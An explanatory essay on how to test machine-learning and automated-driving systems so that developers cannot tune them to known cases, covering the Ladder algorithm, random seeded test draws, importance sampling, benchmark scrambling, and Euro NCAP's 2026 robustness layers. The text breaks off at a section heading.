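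Here too, the Ladder performed much better than its guarantee. With 1,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's inequality still allows errors of more than 30 points. But in their simulation with 4,000 secret labels, the error was no larger than expected without any feedback, even after they adapted the attack to the Ladder. They also re-ran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder changed the order of only a few of the top ten, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In both trials they used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step by requiring a submission to beat the previous best by more than the standard error of the difference between the two.

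The Ladder assumes that each developer has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company with fifty subsidiaries could therefore make the test less accurate by opening an account for each one.

Both algorithms protect only test cases that are kept secret. A carmaker that knows the four speeds at which an authority will test its brakes can run the same tests a thousand times on its own track and see every result directly, without going through either algorithm.

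### Every finite list has a bad system that passes it

The coin-toss example depends on many rounds of feedback, but a developer who has the list of test cases needs none. Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018) prove this in a lemma in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*. Suppose a task assigns a correct response to each of infinitely many situations, and there are at least two possible responses. Then for any finite set of test cases, there is a system that responds correctly to every case in the set and wrongly to everything else. This holds however often each situation occurs in the real world.

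The proof is to build an M that gives the correct response to every case in S and an incorrect one to every other case. Its failure rate in use is then one minus the probability of meeting a case from S. If speed, distance and light vary continuously, that probability is zero, so M fails every time on the road despite its perfect test score.

The lemma matters to buyers because of an argument the economist George Akerlof made in 1970: if buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw and the market fills with "lemons". Akerlof's buyers lack information that the seller has, but Buchsbaum and colleagues point out that the buyer of a diesel car, or a government agency, has the car and could measure anything about it. Neither can measure everything, so they have to settle for a finite test, and a seller who knows the test can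 build to it. Buchsbaum and colleagues mention reports that some Fiat diesels switched off their emission controls after 22 minutes, when the German test lasted 20. If the reports are right, an examiner who sometimes ran the engine for half an hour would have noticed.

A product can be much less perverse than M and still be dangerous. The car with four stored trigger times passed its whole test and failed at 70 per cent of speeds, though its maker never wanted it to fail. M itself is arguably absurd, because to make it wrong everywhere outside the list, its maker would have to know the right response everywhere, and could have sold a perfect system for the same effort. The lemma proves only that a system like M exists, and Buchsbaum and colleagues say that they analyse the worst case, whereas statistical learning theory analyses the typical one.

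A better objection is that real systems, like the steel frames in crash tests, are limited in the forms they can take. If an examiner knew that a developer had chosen from a limited family of designs, passing a few cases would again be evidence of how the system handles the others, and learning theory has exact results of this kind. But the examiner would have to establish that no one tried a design from outside the family at any point in development, which means auditing years of work instead of testing one product. Most modern learning systems also belong to families so flexible that the limit would exclude very little.

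The lemma also applies to secret tests, because for any list of cases there is a bad system that passes. But if the list is secret, the developer can find such a system only by luck. A tester can therefore draw the cases after the developer has submitted the system, or keep a reusable set hidden. For hidden sets, Buchsbaum and colleagues propose a cryptographic method that computes a score without showing either side the other's secrets. Honest developers have reason to welcome either approach, because a sound system has little to lose from unknown cases. A company that volunteers for them gives buyers evidence that its system is sound, since a company with a tuned product would risk failing.

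### The case against fixed certification datasets

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), writing in Austria while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, used the same statistics to argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that no fixed dataset, however carefully assembled, can serve to certify a machine-learning product. They compare such a product to a knife trained to cut apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. In use, it fails on one variety of apple and squashes bent cucumbers. The buyer wants to know how likely the knife is to fail on some vegetable in a private kitchen in Europe, and the only way to find out is to sample vegetables from such kitchens.

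They ask for three things. The developer must define the domain precisely enough that an independent engineer could draw random samples from it, down to the resolution of the camera or the model of X-ray machine. A risk analysis must then set the minimum performance, so that people can tell whether a test result is good enough. Finally, somebody must test the system on independent random samples taken after its training has finished.

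Nessler and colleagues argue that fixed datasets fail the last requirement because once a certificate depends on a dataset, no one can rule out that information from it has reached the training. That information can enter through the training data or through what engineers remember when they design the system. They trace the mistake of certifying with fixed datasets to scientific benchmarks, where researchers use such datasets only to compare methods.

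They go too far in calling every breach of this separation "cheating" and saying that it invalidates the results. The developer who calculated the trigger time from the speed also used information from the test, and made a better car. Thresholdout and the Ladder also show that an examiner can let some information out and still limit the damage. But a breach does remove the guarantee that a certificate is supposed to provide.

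*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, although statisticians had prescribed keeping them locked away. Popular sets were used for years, and the rankings they produced largely held up on other data, but the accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Researchers mainly need the ranking. An approval authority needs more than that, because it has to tell one failure in a hundred cases from one in a thousand.

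Nessler and colleagues concede that random testing on that scale is expensive. An examiner needs about 3,000 random cases without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases. The researchers would let the examiner use some synthetic cases, and sample dangerous parts of the domain more heavily and correct for it afterwards, if the examiner can justify each departure from random sampling mathematically. They also admit that no formula can capture everything that will arise in a real application, so the definition of the domain has to describe in words how to collect a sample. Two engineers may read that description differently, and a developer who helps to write it can leave out difficult cases.

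### When announcing the test beats hiding it

Even if a developer could tune a system to a known test, doing so may not be worth the trouble, and hiding the test may not produce better work. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) compared exam questions with police patrols to examine whether an authority should announce or hide what it will check. Students who skip part of the syllabus are like drivers who speed on part of a road, and in both cases the authority can check only a small part of the syllabus or the road.

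In a hypothetical example, police have ten patrols on a 100-mile road, and each patrol catches every speeder on one mile. The fine is $50. If the police keep the locations secret, a driver who speeds on any given mile has a 10 per cent chance of being fined, so the expected fine is $5 a mile. A driver who values speeding at $3 a mile will obey the limit along the whole road, while one who values it at $8 will speed the whole way and pay the occasional fine. If the police announce the locations, both drivers will obey the limit on those ten miles and speed on the other 90.

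Announcing where the patrols are therefore loses 90 miles of good behaviour from the first driver and gains ten from the second. In general, let P be the penalty for failing a checked case, c the effort needed to get one case right, and m the number of cases checked out of N. If c is below P·m/N, a hidden test produces effort on all N cases. If c is between P·m/N and P, a hidden test produces no effort, while an announced test produces effort on the m listed cases. If c is above P, neither test produces any effort. Hiding the patrols produces more good behaviour overall if more than one driver in ten is of the first kind.

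Lazear concludes that incentives must be concentrated where people find effort difficult. An examiner should tell students who find learning hard exactly what the test will contain, because they would give up if they could be asked anything. A vaguer standard works better for abler students. High checking costs also favour announcing what will be checked, since fewer checks make P·m/N smaller. IIHS reasoned similarly when it let carmakers strengthen the driver's side before the passenger's.

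The penalty for failing, P, matters as much as the cost of preparing. In an approval test P is huge, so developers will prepare for the whole domain even if the examiner checks very little of it. In a voluntary rating P is much smaller. If preparing for everything is expensive, a company may choose to risk failing a hidden test, and the rating organisation would then have achieved more by publishing a short list of scenarios.

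Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) studied a middle way in policing in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*. A crackdown is a spell of heavy checking that the police announce in advance and aim at an arbitrarily chosen place, time or group. They show that such crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. On the invented road, the police could announce that all ten patrols will be somewhere on the first 60 miles, without saying where. The expected fine on that stretch would then rise to $8.33 a mile, enough to deter even the second driver.

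| Value of speeding to the driver, per mile | Miles driven legally if locations are secret | If locations are announced | If only the 60-mile stretch is announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| $8 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| $60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A committee could do the equivalent by declaring a narrower domain and drawing the test cases secretly from it. Developers would then have no reason to prepare for anything outside that domain, so the committee should be sure that what it excludes is where failures do the least harm.

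The road model treats every case as a separate piece of work, which is a weakness when it is applied to machine-learning systems. Learning one chapter of a syllabus may do little for the next, but an engineer who calculates the trigger time from the speed fixes the system for every speed at once. If such a general fix exists and takes only a little more work than patching the listed cases, a hidden test is clearly better than an announced one, because the developer doesn't know which cases to patch. Lazear's argument for announcing the cases applies in full if there is no general fix and each case needs its own work.

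So tuning to a known test is possible, and it can benefit developers, depending on the effort and penalties involved. How often they do it, and how much it inflates their scores, has to be measured. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest a possible reason: a team that uses the public score only to check whether its latest version is well ahead of its previous best is behaving as if the Ladder were already in place.

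## Drawing test cases at random

Developers cannot tune a system to test cases that nobody has chosen yet. If the examiner draws the cases at random after the developer hands over the system, the developer's best preparation is to make the system work across the whole declared domain. With cases drawn this way, the carmaker that stored four trigger times would not have known which speeds to store them for.

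### From a published range to a published draw

The steps have to come in a fixed order:

1. The examiner publishes the declared domain and how likely each value is. In the pedestrian scenario, every car speed from 10 to 60 km/h might be equally likely, with one case in ten at night.
2. The developer submits the final system. The examiner stores a digital fingerprint of the software, so that any later change would show.
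3. The examiner draws the cases with a program that anyone can inspect.
4. The laboratory runs every case and counts every result. If the examiner could drop a case after seeing the outcome, the draw would no longer be random.
5. The examiner publishes the cases, the program and the random seed.

A program generates its whole series of "random" choices from a number called the random seed, so the same seed always produces the same draw. Whoever picks the seed could try thousands and keep one whose draw suits a company they favour.

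SMT-COMP, a yearly competition between SMT solvers, has a way to prevent this. An SMT solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. In 2025 SMT-COMP froze its library of problems on 31 May, accepted final versions of the solvers until 27 June, and took the last number needed for its seed from the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) explains how the seed is calculated. Each entrant submits a number along with the solver. The organisers add these numbers up, then add 100 times the opening value of the exchange's composite index, dropping any decimals left over. An opening value of 20,123.45 would add 2,012,345. The organisers can't choose the index's value, the entrants don't know it when they submit, and anyone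 can check the sum.

A seed that will be published after the draw should be hard to guess beforehand. For a 2026 contest between another kind of solver, CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* (2026) gives the selection program, its input files and the seed, which was 2026. Outsiders can repeat the draw exactly, but an entrant who had the files and guessed the seed could have done so before the contest.

### Unpredictable before the test, repeatable after it

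Saigol (2019), in *Extending automotive certification processes to handle autonomous vehicles*, set out what regulators would need from tests of self-driving cars. Saigol worked at Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre for transport and cities. One requirement is that carmakers should not be able to design to the test, which randomisation would help to prevent. This seems to conflict with another requirement, that tests should be repeatable.

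Randomly drawn test cases can be both unpredictable and repeatable. Nobody knows the cases until the carmaker has submitted the car, but afterwards its engineers can use the seed and the recorded values to repeat a failed case as often as they like. A second laboratory can also repeat the whole test with a new seed. It will get different cases, but with enough of them it should find a similar failure rate.

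Test cases are easiest to repeat exactly in simulation. On a track, the wind and road surface change, so the laboratory has to record those too. Some driving software also responds differently to identical situations, so even an exact copy of a test case may not reproduce a failure.

Saigol's talk also presented MUSICC, a scenario library that Connected Places Catapult developed in a project led by the UK Department for Transport. A regulator can search it for scenarios that match the conditions a car is designed for. MUSICC then generates several concrete scenarios from each abstract one, for example by moving a situation from a three-lane British road to a four-lane one, or to a three-lane road in France. Companies can install a private copy and keep it up to date with the regulator's scenarios, so they know the types of situation but not which versions they will face. The project ran from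 2018 to 2020 as a proof of concept, and its code is now open source. The project showed that a regulator could store and vary scenarios like this, but a prototype can't show whether carmakers would tune less as a result.

### How many draws it takes

Suppose a system fails in a share p of the domain, where p takes account of how likely each case is. One random case misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

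1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of the domain where the system fails | Chance that 10 draws catch it | Chance that 59 draws catch it | Draws needed for a 95% chance | Chance that a fixed suite catches it, if the developer has tuned the system to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3 | 0 |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 | 0 |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 59 | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 299 | 0 |
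| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 2,995 | 0 |

The car with the stored trigger times belongs in the top row. Tests at three random speeds would expose it 97 per cent of the time, but tests at the four published speeds never would, however often the laboratory repeated them.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when n draws produce no failures. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is the failure rate p at which n passes in a row would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So, with 95 per cent confidence, a system that passes 300 random cases fails in no more than about 1 per cent of the domain. If it fails one of the 300, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent. A fixed suite of any length gives no such limit if the developer knew the cases.

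The draws must be independent, so a large number of runs can be misleading. Khastgir, Dhadyalla and colleagues (2017), in *Test Scenario Generation for Driving Simulators Using Constrained Randomization Technique*, generated 150 scenarios with 20 test cases each, or 3,000 runs. If a system passed 3,000 independent draws, the limit would be 0.1 per cent. But cases from the same scenario resemble each other. In the extreme case, where all 20 always pass or fail together, the 3,000 runs count as only 150 independent draws and the limit is 2 per cent.

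Random draws also make the verdict depend partly on luck. Suppose an authority demands 59 passes out of 59. A car that fails in 1 per cent of the domain will be rejected 45 per cent of the time, while one that fails in 5 per cent will pass about one time in twenty. If its maker may try again with a new draw each time, the worse car has a 39 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Where the failures are of a kind the authority could tolerate at all, it can reduce both errors by drawing more cases and allowing a few failures, though it still needs to limit retries. With 300 draws and up to eight failures allowed, the better car is rejected less than 0.5 per cent of the time and the worse one passes less than 4 per cent of the time.

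Rankings have a similar problem. If two systems both handle 90 per cent of the domain and each is tested on its own random 100 cases, their scores will differ by more than eight points about one time in twenty. Giving everyone the same cases removes much of this luck, and SMT-COMP can do that because all its entrants submit by the same deadline. An authority that receives new cars throughout the year can't, because once the first carmaker has seen the cases, later ones could tune their cars to them.

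### More weight on dangerous cases

A random draw can miss a whole part of the domain. If one case in ten takes place at night, a draw of 20 cases will include no night cases 12 per cent of the time. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the domain into parts and drawing a set number from each, say ten by day and ten at night. The examiner then has to weight the results by each part's share of the domain. If the car passes all ten day cases and fails three at night, its estimated failure rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 30% = 3 per cent, although it failed 15 per cent of the runs.

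SMT-COMP similarly draws problems at random from a library. For a type of logic with more than 1,000 problems, the organisers take 500 plus a tenth of the number above 1,000, so 21,000 problems yield 2,500. They first pick one problem at random from each new family (a group of problems with a common origin), then draw the rest with equal probability. They leave out problems that every solver in recent years has solved in under a second. These choices would distort an estimate of how often a solver succeeds in general, but the competition is mainly meant to rank solvers.

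Serious crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that even a stratified test may never produce one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, deal with this in what they call the Driving Intelligence Test. The car drives through simulated traffic in which other drivers make dangerous moves far more often than in reality. Each simulated trip x then counts with the weight

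W(x) = P(x) / q(x),

where P is its probability in real traffic and q its probability in the simulation. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one real trip in 10,000, and the simulator makes it happen on one trip in ten. Each of those trips then gets a weight of 1/1,000. If 1,000 simulated trips include 100 such cut-ins and 20 of these end in a crash, with no other crashes, the estimate is 20 × (1/1,000) / 1,000, or two crashes per 100,000 real trips. Finding 20 crashes in unaltered traffic would have taken about a million trips.

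The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applied this test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The correction is only as accurate as P, the model of real traffic. The paper checked its model against five years of crash data from Michigan, and the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality.

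Testing dangerous cases more often can be expected to find faults sooner only if the examiner knows something about the system. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, proved that without such knowledge, all ways of distributing the draws over the same set of cases are equally efficient on average. The average covers every conceivable system, including cars that crash only on empty roads. Real cars probably have more trouble with sudden cut-ins than with empty roads, so giving cut-ins extra weight is still sensible. But a committee should keep drawing some cases from every part of the domain, because learning systems can fail in places that look easy.

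Giving too much weight to danger also produces impossible tests. At 50 km/h, the car in the braking example has to start braking at least 0.87 seconds before it would hit the dummy, so it can't stop for a pedestrian who appears half a second before impact. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found that most methods for generating critical tests ignore such limits and reject vehicles without good reason. Tests can also be too easy. If a traffic light stays green long enough for a car to pass without changing speed, a careful system and a reckless one get the same result.

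### How the 2026 assessment picks its cases

Another part of the assessment by Liu and colleagues, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a human driving test and selects its cases differently. It covers 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic or responding to a car that cuts in. For cut-ins, the researchers extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard a car would have to brake in each possible case. They left out cases that need almost no braking and cases where no car could avoid a crash, and sampled the rest more densely where the risk was higher. They ran 783 test cases across the 14 skills, each three times. A single collision meant failing the skill, and Autoware.Universe passed six of the 14.

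The number of cases matters even for a system this weak. In the unprotected left turn, about 2.6 per cent of runs ended in a collision. At that rate, a set of ten runs would include no collision about three times in four.

Liu and colleagues want to certify that a car avoids collisions across the whole range of these cases, so they don't draw them according to how often they occur on the road. Unlike the 3/n limit, their confidence level therefore relies on the assumption that a car which passes one case will very probably pass the cases around it. They assume that this neighbourhood is smaller where the risk is high. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure within the neighbourhood to zero.

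That is a strong assumption about a learning system. The car with the stored trigger times passes at 40 km/h and fails at 45. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that, for most of them, passing a dangerous case did not guarantee passing a less dangerous one. Drawing cases independently at random requires no assumption about neighbouring cases. The 783 cases would also lose much of their value if developers could practise on them, but a committee could use the same selection method to generate a new set for each car.

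### Choosing which quantities to vary

An examiner can randomise only the quantities that someone has chosen to include. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, uses three numbers to describe another car cutting in: the two cars' speeds along the road and the sideways speed of the car changing lanes. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, asked whether simplifications like this change the verdict.

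They took 362 cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways, along with 819 cases in which the car ahead swerved out to reveal a slower one, and 482 in which it braked hard. They simulated each at ten following distances, first with the recorded movements and then with simplified ones. Four computer models of a careful driver stood in for real automated cars. In the braking cases, a simplified description much like the regulation's, using the braking car's starting speed, final speed and average deceleration, gave results that agreed poorly with those from the recorded movements for most combinations of driver model and pass criterion. The main error was a missed failure, in which a model failed with the recorded movement but passed with the simplified one. Average deceleration can be the same for steady braking and for gentle braking that suddenly becomes hard.

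Other simplifications had the opposite effect. Treating a lane change as instantaneous left the driver model less time to react and generally produced failures that did not occur with the recorded traffic. The number of failures also depended on the pass criterion. In the same 8,190 simulations of a car swerving out, one driver model collided 65 times but came within a second of a collision 1,219 times.

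A committee could draw a million cases from the simplified description and never see the sudden braking. Adding quantities helps, but each one enlarges the domain, which makes the domain harder to cover and the likelihood of the combinations harder to estimate. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require a justification for the chosen parameters that takes account of the system, the scenario and the pass criterion.

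Even with well-chosen quantities, a case that is difficult for one car may be easy for another. *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2020) showed this with three versions of a system that changes lanes behind another car. Version A planned for a gap of 0.5 seconds. Version B increased the gap to 1.2 seconds, and version C was B with a slower speed control. For each version, a search program ran 400 simulations to find the most dangerous case it could. The researchers then tried each case on all three versions. The table shows the smallest margin, in metres, above the required safety distance. A negative number is a violation.

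| Test case | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case found for A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Worst case found for B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Worst case found for C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

Version A comes 14 metres too close in its own worst case but comfortably passes those found for B and C. An examiner who had kept only those two cases would have approved it. Hauer and colleagues therefore advise keeping the scenario with its open parameters and generating new test cases for each system, though they accept that an engineer may sometimes have good reason to reuse a case. Three versions and one manoeuvre are too few to show how often old cases miss a fault, and any of the three cases would have caught version C.

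Their solution is to search for each system's weak points rather than draw cases at random. In a follow-up, Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt criticise replaying recorded drives as generally equivalent to purely random testing, because a random case is often irrelevant to the system. They are probably right when the aim is to find faults. But a search stops at the worst cases it can find, so its results don't show how much of the domain is affected, and a long enough search will find some weakness in almost any car. An approval authority that wants a failure rate needs random draws, and it can add a search to learn how bad the failures get.

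### Disguised problems and random ones

SMT-COMP draws its problems from a public library, so a program could cheat simply by recognising each problem and looking up the answer. To prevent this, the organisers scramble the problems. According to Weber's *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks*, the scrambler replaces names, shuffles the order of statements and randomly turns "a is less than b" into "b is greater than a", without changing the answer.

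Weber showed that the scrambler in use since 2011 hid almost nothing. It numbered the names in the order in which they appeared in the original, so a program could sort everything else into a standard order and identify the problem. Weber wrote such a program, and it correctly answered all 154,238 problems of the 2015 main track in 7,729 seconds. The best results from real solvers on each problem added up to 1,721,874 seconds, with 482 problems unsolved. The remedy was to shuffle the numbered names as well. Matching two problems then becomes as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure, for which no fast general method was known.

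Scrambling stops a solver from recognising a problem but leaves the problem itself unchanged, so a solver tuned to the library's problems keeps its advantage. Weber also found that 21,084 of the library's 196,375 single-question problems were exact duplicates, and that one problem appeared 885 times. Drawing at random from such a library unintentionally gives that problem 885 times the weight of one that appears once.

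VNN-COMP, a competition in verifying neural networks, goes further by generating new test cases. The competing tools try to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in some range, or to find an input that breaks the limits. In 2025, teams had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In one benchmark, from the aerospace company Collins, a network estimates how long an aircraft part will last. A script with an adjustable seed picks data points at random and generates questions about them, such as whether the estimate stays stable when some inputs change by 5 to 40 per cent. For 2026, VNN-COMP asks everyone who proposes a benchmark to include a way to generate test cases from a seed.

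The questions are new, but the networks in such a benchmark can stay the same, and teams can tune their tools to those. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, report that the rules allowed tuning for each benchmark so that teams could show their tools at their best. They suggest restricting this in future, and mention generating random networks as well as random questions. Tuning is not essential, since Kaulen and colleagues list a tool in second place for 2025 whose makers say it needs none. The winning team had proposed several of the benchmarks itself. The rules allow this, and the participants vote on which benchmarks count, but the people who wrote a generator usually know best what kinds of questions it tends to produce.

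### Tuning to the generator

Computer games provided early measurements of how much variety a learning system needs. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a platform game that builds a new level from each random seed. They trained software players on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on new ones. Players trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on those they had trained on, and some gap remained even at 16,000. A year later the same group extended the experiment to 16 games with the Procgen benchmark, and in some of them players needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. These were small networks that learned each game from scratch, so the numbers don't carry over to current systems, but they do show that a system can memorise a few hundred random cases once they are published.

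Later work found a fault that testing on more levels from the same generator would not have revealed. In CoinRun the coin always lies at the far end of the level. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere after training, and the players often ran past it to the end. The players had learned to go to the end of the level, which always led them to the coin on levels from the original generator. An examiner drawing fresh levels from that generator would have measured a generalisation gap close to zero.

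Road tests can have the same weakness. To make their cut-in cases easy to run on a track, Liu and colleagues have the other car keep a constant speed, follow a fixed curve and ignore what the tested car does. Human drivers don't reliably do any of these things. A developer who tuned a car on thousands of such cut-ins could end up with one that relies on the other driver never braking, and that car would still pass every newly drawn case. Tuning on generated cases does no harm where they behave like real traffic, so the committee has to check whether they do. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest simulating recorded traffic alongside the generated cases, which would show when the simplified scenarios stop being adequate. A car that passes the generated cut-ins but fails the recorded ones may have learned to rely on the generator's simplifications.

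## Changing known cases slightly: Euro NCAP's 2026 tests

A committee can sometimes find out whether a system depends on known test cases without writing new ones. It can use modification, which means taking a case that developers know well, changing a detail that should make little difference, and running it again. The task stays the same, so a system that has learned it should do about as well as before. A large drop in performance suggests that the system relied on the detail. Researchers test language models in a similar way by changing the names and numbers in mathematics problems.

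A changed case may also be harder than the original. The car with four stored trigger times stops at 40 km/h but hits the dummy at 45 km/h. That alone proves little, because any car needs more room to stop at a higher speed. But the car also hits the dummy at 35 km/h, and a sound braking system that copes with 40 km/h does not fail at 35 km/h. Failure on an easier version of a known case is therefore strong evidence that the system depends on the original. When the new version is harder, the examiner has to work out how much of the drop in performance is due to the added difficulty.

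Euro NCAP made modification part of its crash-avoidance tests in January 2026, and its rules show how this works on a real test track.

### Why the programme changed

Euro NCAP has rated automatic emergency braking since 2014. It started with low-speed rear-end collisions and gradually added pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and junctions. Its protocol for a standard test requires a plain background and no stray vehicles or objects within 5 metres of the car's path. Robots steer the car so that every run follows the same line. This makes the results repeatable, but it also means a car can earn full marks without its software having to detect a pedestrian on a cluttered street.

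Palao, Schram and colleagues write in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the tests are changing because a manufacturer can optimise a system for a narrow set of test conditions and score highly, and the system may then do worse under small, realistic variations. Adriano Palao, who manages Euro NCAP's driver-assistance tests, said in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up* that moving the car slightly to one side, or putting another car next to the target, had "a tremendous effect" when Euro NCAP tried it. He concluded that some manufacturers were "sub-optimising their systems to perform well in our tests", while others had designed theirs for real roads. Michiel van Ratingen, the programme's secretary general, told CarExpert that the temptation to optimise for the tests is always there, because a company that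 pays its engineers to deliver five stars will get a car optimised for five stars.

These statements deserve some weight because they come from people who have seen the test results and are admitting a weakness in their own ratings. But these people were also presenting a new scheme, which gave them a reason to stress the faults of the old one, and they named no company and gave no figures. A drop in performance after a small change shows that a system is fragile, but it takes further evidence to show that knowledge of the test caused the fragility. A cautious developer might instead have made the car slower to brake in cluttered surroundings to avoid false alarms.

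### From four cases to a grid

The new tests for frontal collisions are worth 60 points, which Euro NCAP divides roughly 80/10/10.

| Part of the test | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard range | The basic combinations of speed and impact position | 48 |
| Extended range | Harder combinations, such as higher speeds or a smaller overlap between the vehicles | 6 |
| Robustness layers | A controlled change to one further detail, such as the target's direction, the lighting or objects at the roadside | 6 |

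The lane-departure tests follow the same pattern. The low-speed collision tests have the wider ranges but will not get robustness layers before 2029.

The ranges have grown considerably in the scenario where the tested car follows another car that suddenly brakes. According to Palao and colleagues, the old version used one speed and one impact position, with two following distances and two rates of braking, which made four test cases. The new one has eleven speeds, from 30 to 130 km/h, and seven impact positions, from a full overlap to a glancing contact at either corner, which makes a grid of 77 test cases. The following distance and the rate of braking are now fixed within the grid and vary only in the robustness layers.

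Most of the protection against tuning probably comes from these larger grids, which carry 90 per cent of the points. The frontal tests have about 900 cells in total, and the manufacturer doesn't know which ones the laboratory will run. When a test has another car or a motorcycle crossing at a junction, the laboratory also picks at random whether that vehicle comes from the left or the right.

However, the grid's speeds are 10 km/h apart, so a car with one stored trigger time for each speed would pass whichever cells the laboratory drew and could still fail at speeds in between. Van Ratingen wants to replace fixed points with a "domain definition", under which Euro NCAP may test at any speed between two limits. The 2026 grids don't yet do this for the car's own speed. Palao and colleagues describe testing across whole ranges as an aim for 2029 and later.

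### How the laboratory checks a car

Euro NCAP cannot run 900 cases on every car, so it asks the manufacturer for predictions and checks a sample:

1. Before testing begins, the manufacturer predicts a result for every cell as a colour. For a car approaching a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h, green means no contact, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, orange up to 20, brown up to 30, and red anything faster. The manufacturer can support its predictions with approved simulations or simply state them. It also says which robustness layers the car can handle.
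2. Euro NCAP randomly selects three to five cells from the standard range of each scenario and two from the extended range, leaving out those for which the manufacturer predicted red.
3. For each scenario it also selects one layer at random from those that a laboratory can apply on the track and that the manufacturer has claimed. The laboratory applies this layer to all the selected cells in the standard range.
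4. If the result is at least as good as the predicted colour, allowing a tolerance of 2 km/h, the car passes and the laboratory goes on to the next cell with the same layer.
5. If the result is worse, the car has failed that layer for the scenario. The laboratory repeats the cell without the layer and runs the remaining standard cells without it too.
6. If the car fails the same layer in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, such as pedestrians, it loses that layer in every scenario with that road user.

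If a car fails a test that has no layer, the manufacturer can dispute the result and pay for two more runs, both of which the car must pass. The rules do not offer these extra runs for a test with a layer.

A car can earn robustness points in a scenario only if it has earned at least half of the scenario's standard-range points. Otherwise, a system that barely works could earn robustness points by performing just as poorly when the pedestrian is in a different place.

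The layers that laboratories routinely apply on the track change how the target moves or how the tested car is driven. A pedestrian who normally walks at 5 km/h may instead walk at 3 or 8 km/h, or cross at an angle of up to 20 degrees. In another layer, a human takes over from the steering robot four seconds before impact and drives in a relaxed way, perhaps while looking at a phone. A car that relied on the robot's perfectly straight line would do worse.

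### When a changed case is also harder

Changing the braking scenario can alter its difficulty. Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h and the tested car can brake at 8 m/s², as in the earlier example. In the standard case, it follows one second behind a car that brakes at 4 m/s². The table shows how long the tested car can wait after the car in front starts braking before it must brake too, ignoring the short time that brakes take to reach full force.

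| Change | Longest safe wait | Result the protocol requires |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard case) | 1.9 s | The predicted colour |
| Car in front brakes at 2 instead of 4 | 3.2 s | As good as in the standard range |
| Car in front brakes at 6 instead of 4 | 1.3 s | Anything but red |
| Gap of 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 1.3 s | Anything but red |
| Gap of 1.5 s instead of 1 s | 2.4 s | Anything but red |

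When the car in front brakes more gently than in the standard case, the tested car has 1.3 seconds longer to react. If it still does worse, it probably depends on the usual rate of braking. When the car in front brakes harder, some loss of performance is expected, so the protocol accepts any result except red. Similarly, a car must do as well as usual with a slower pedestrian but only has to avoid red with a faster one.

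The last row is harder to justify because a car may drop from green to brown without failing, even though a longer gap makes the case easier. Euro NCAP would get better evidence of dependence, at no extra cost, if it required the standard result whenever a change makes the case easier.

### What small changes did to four cars

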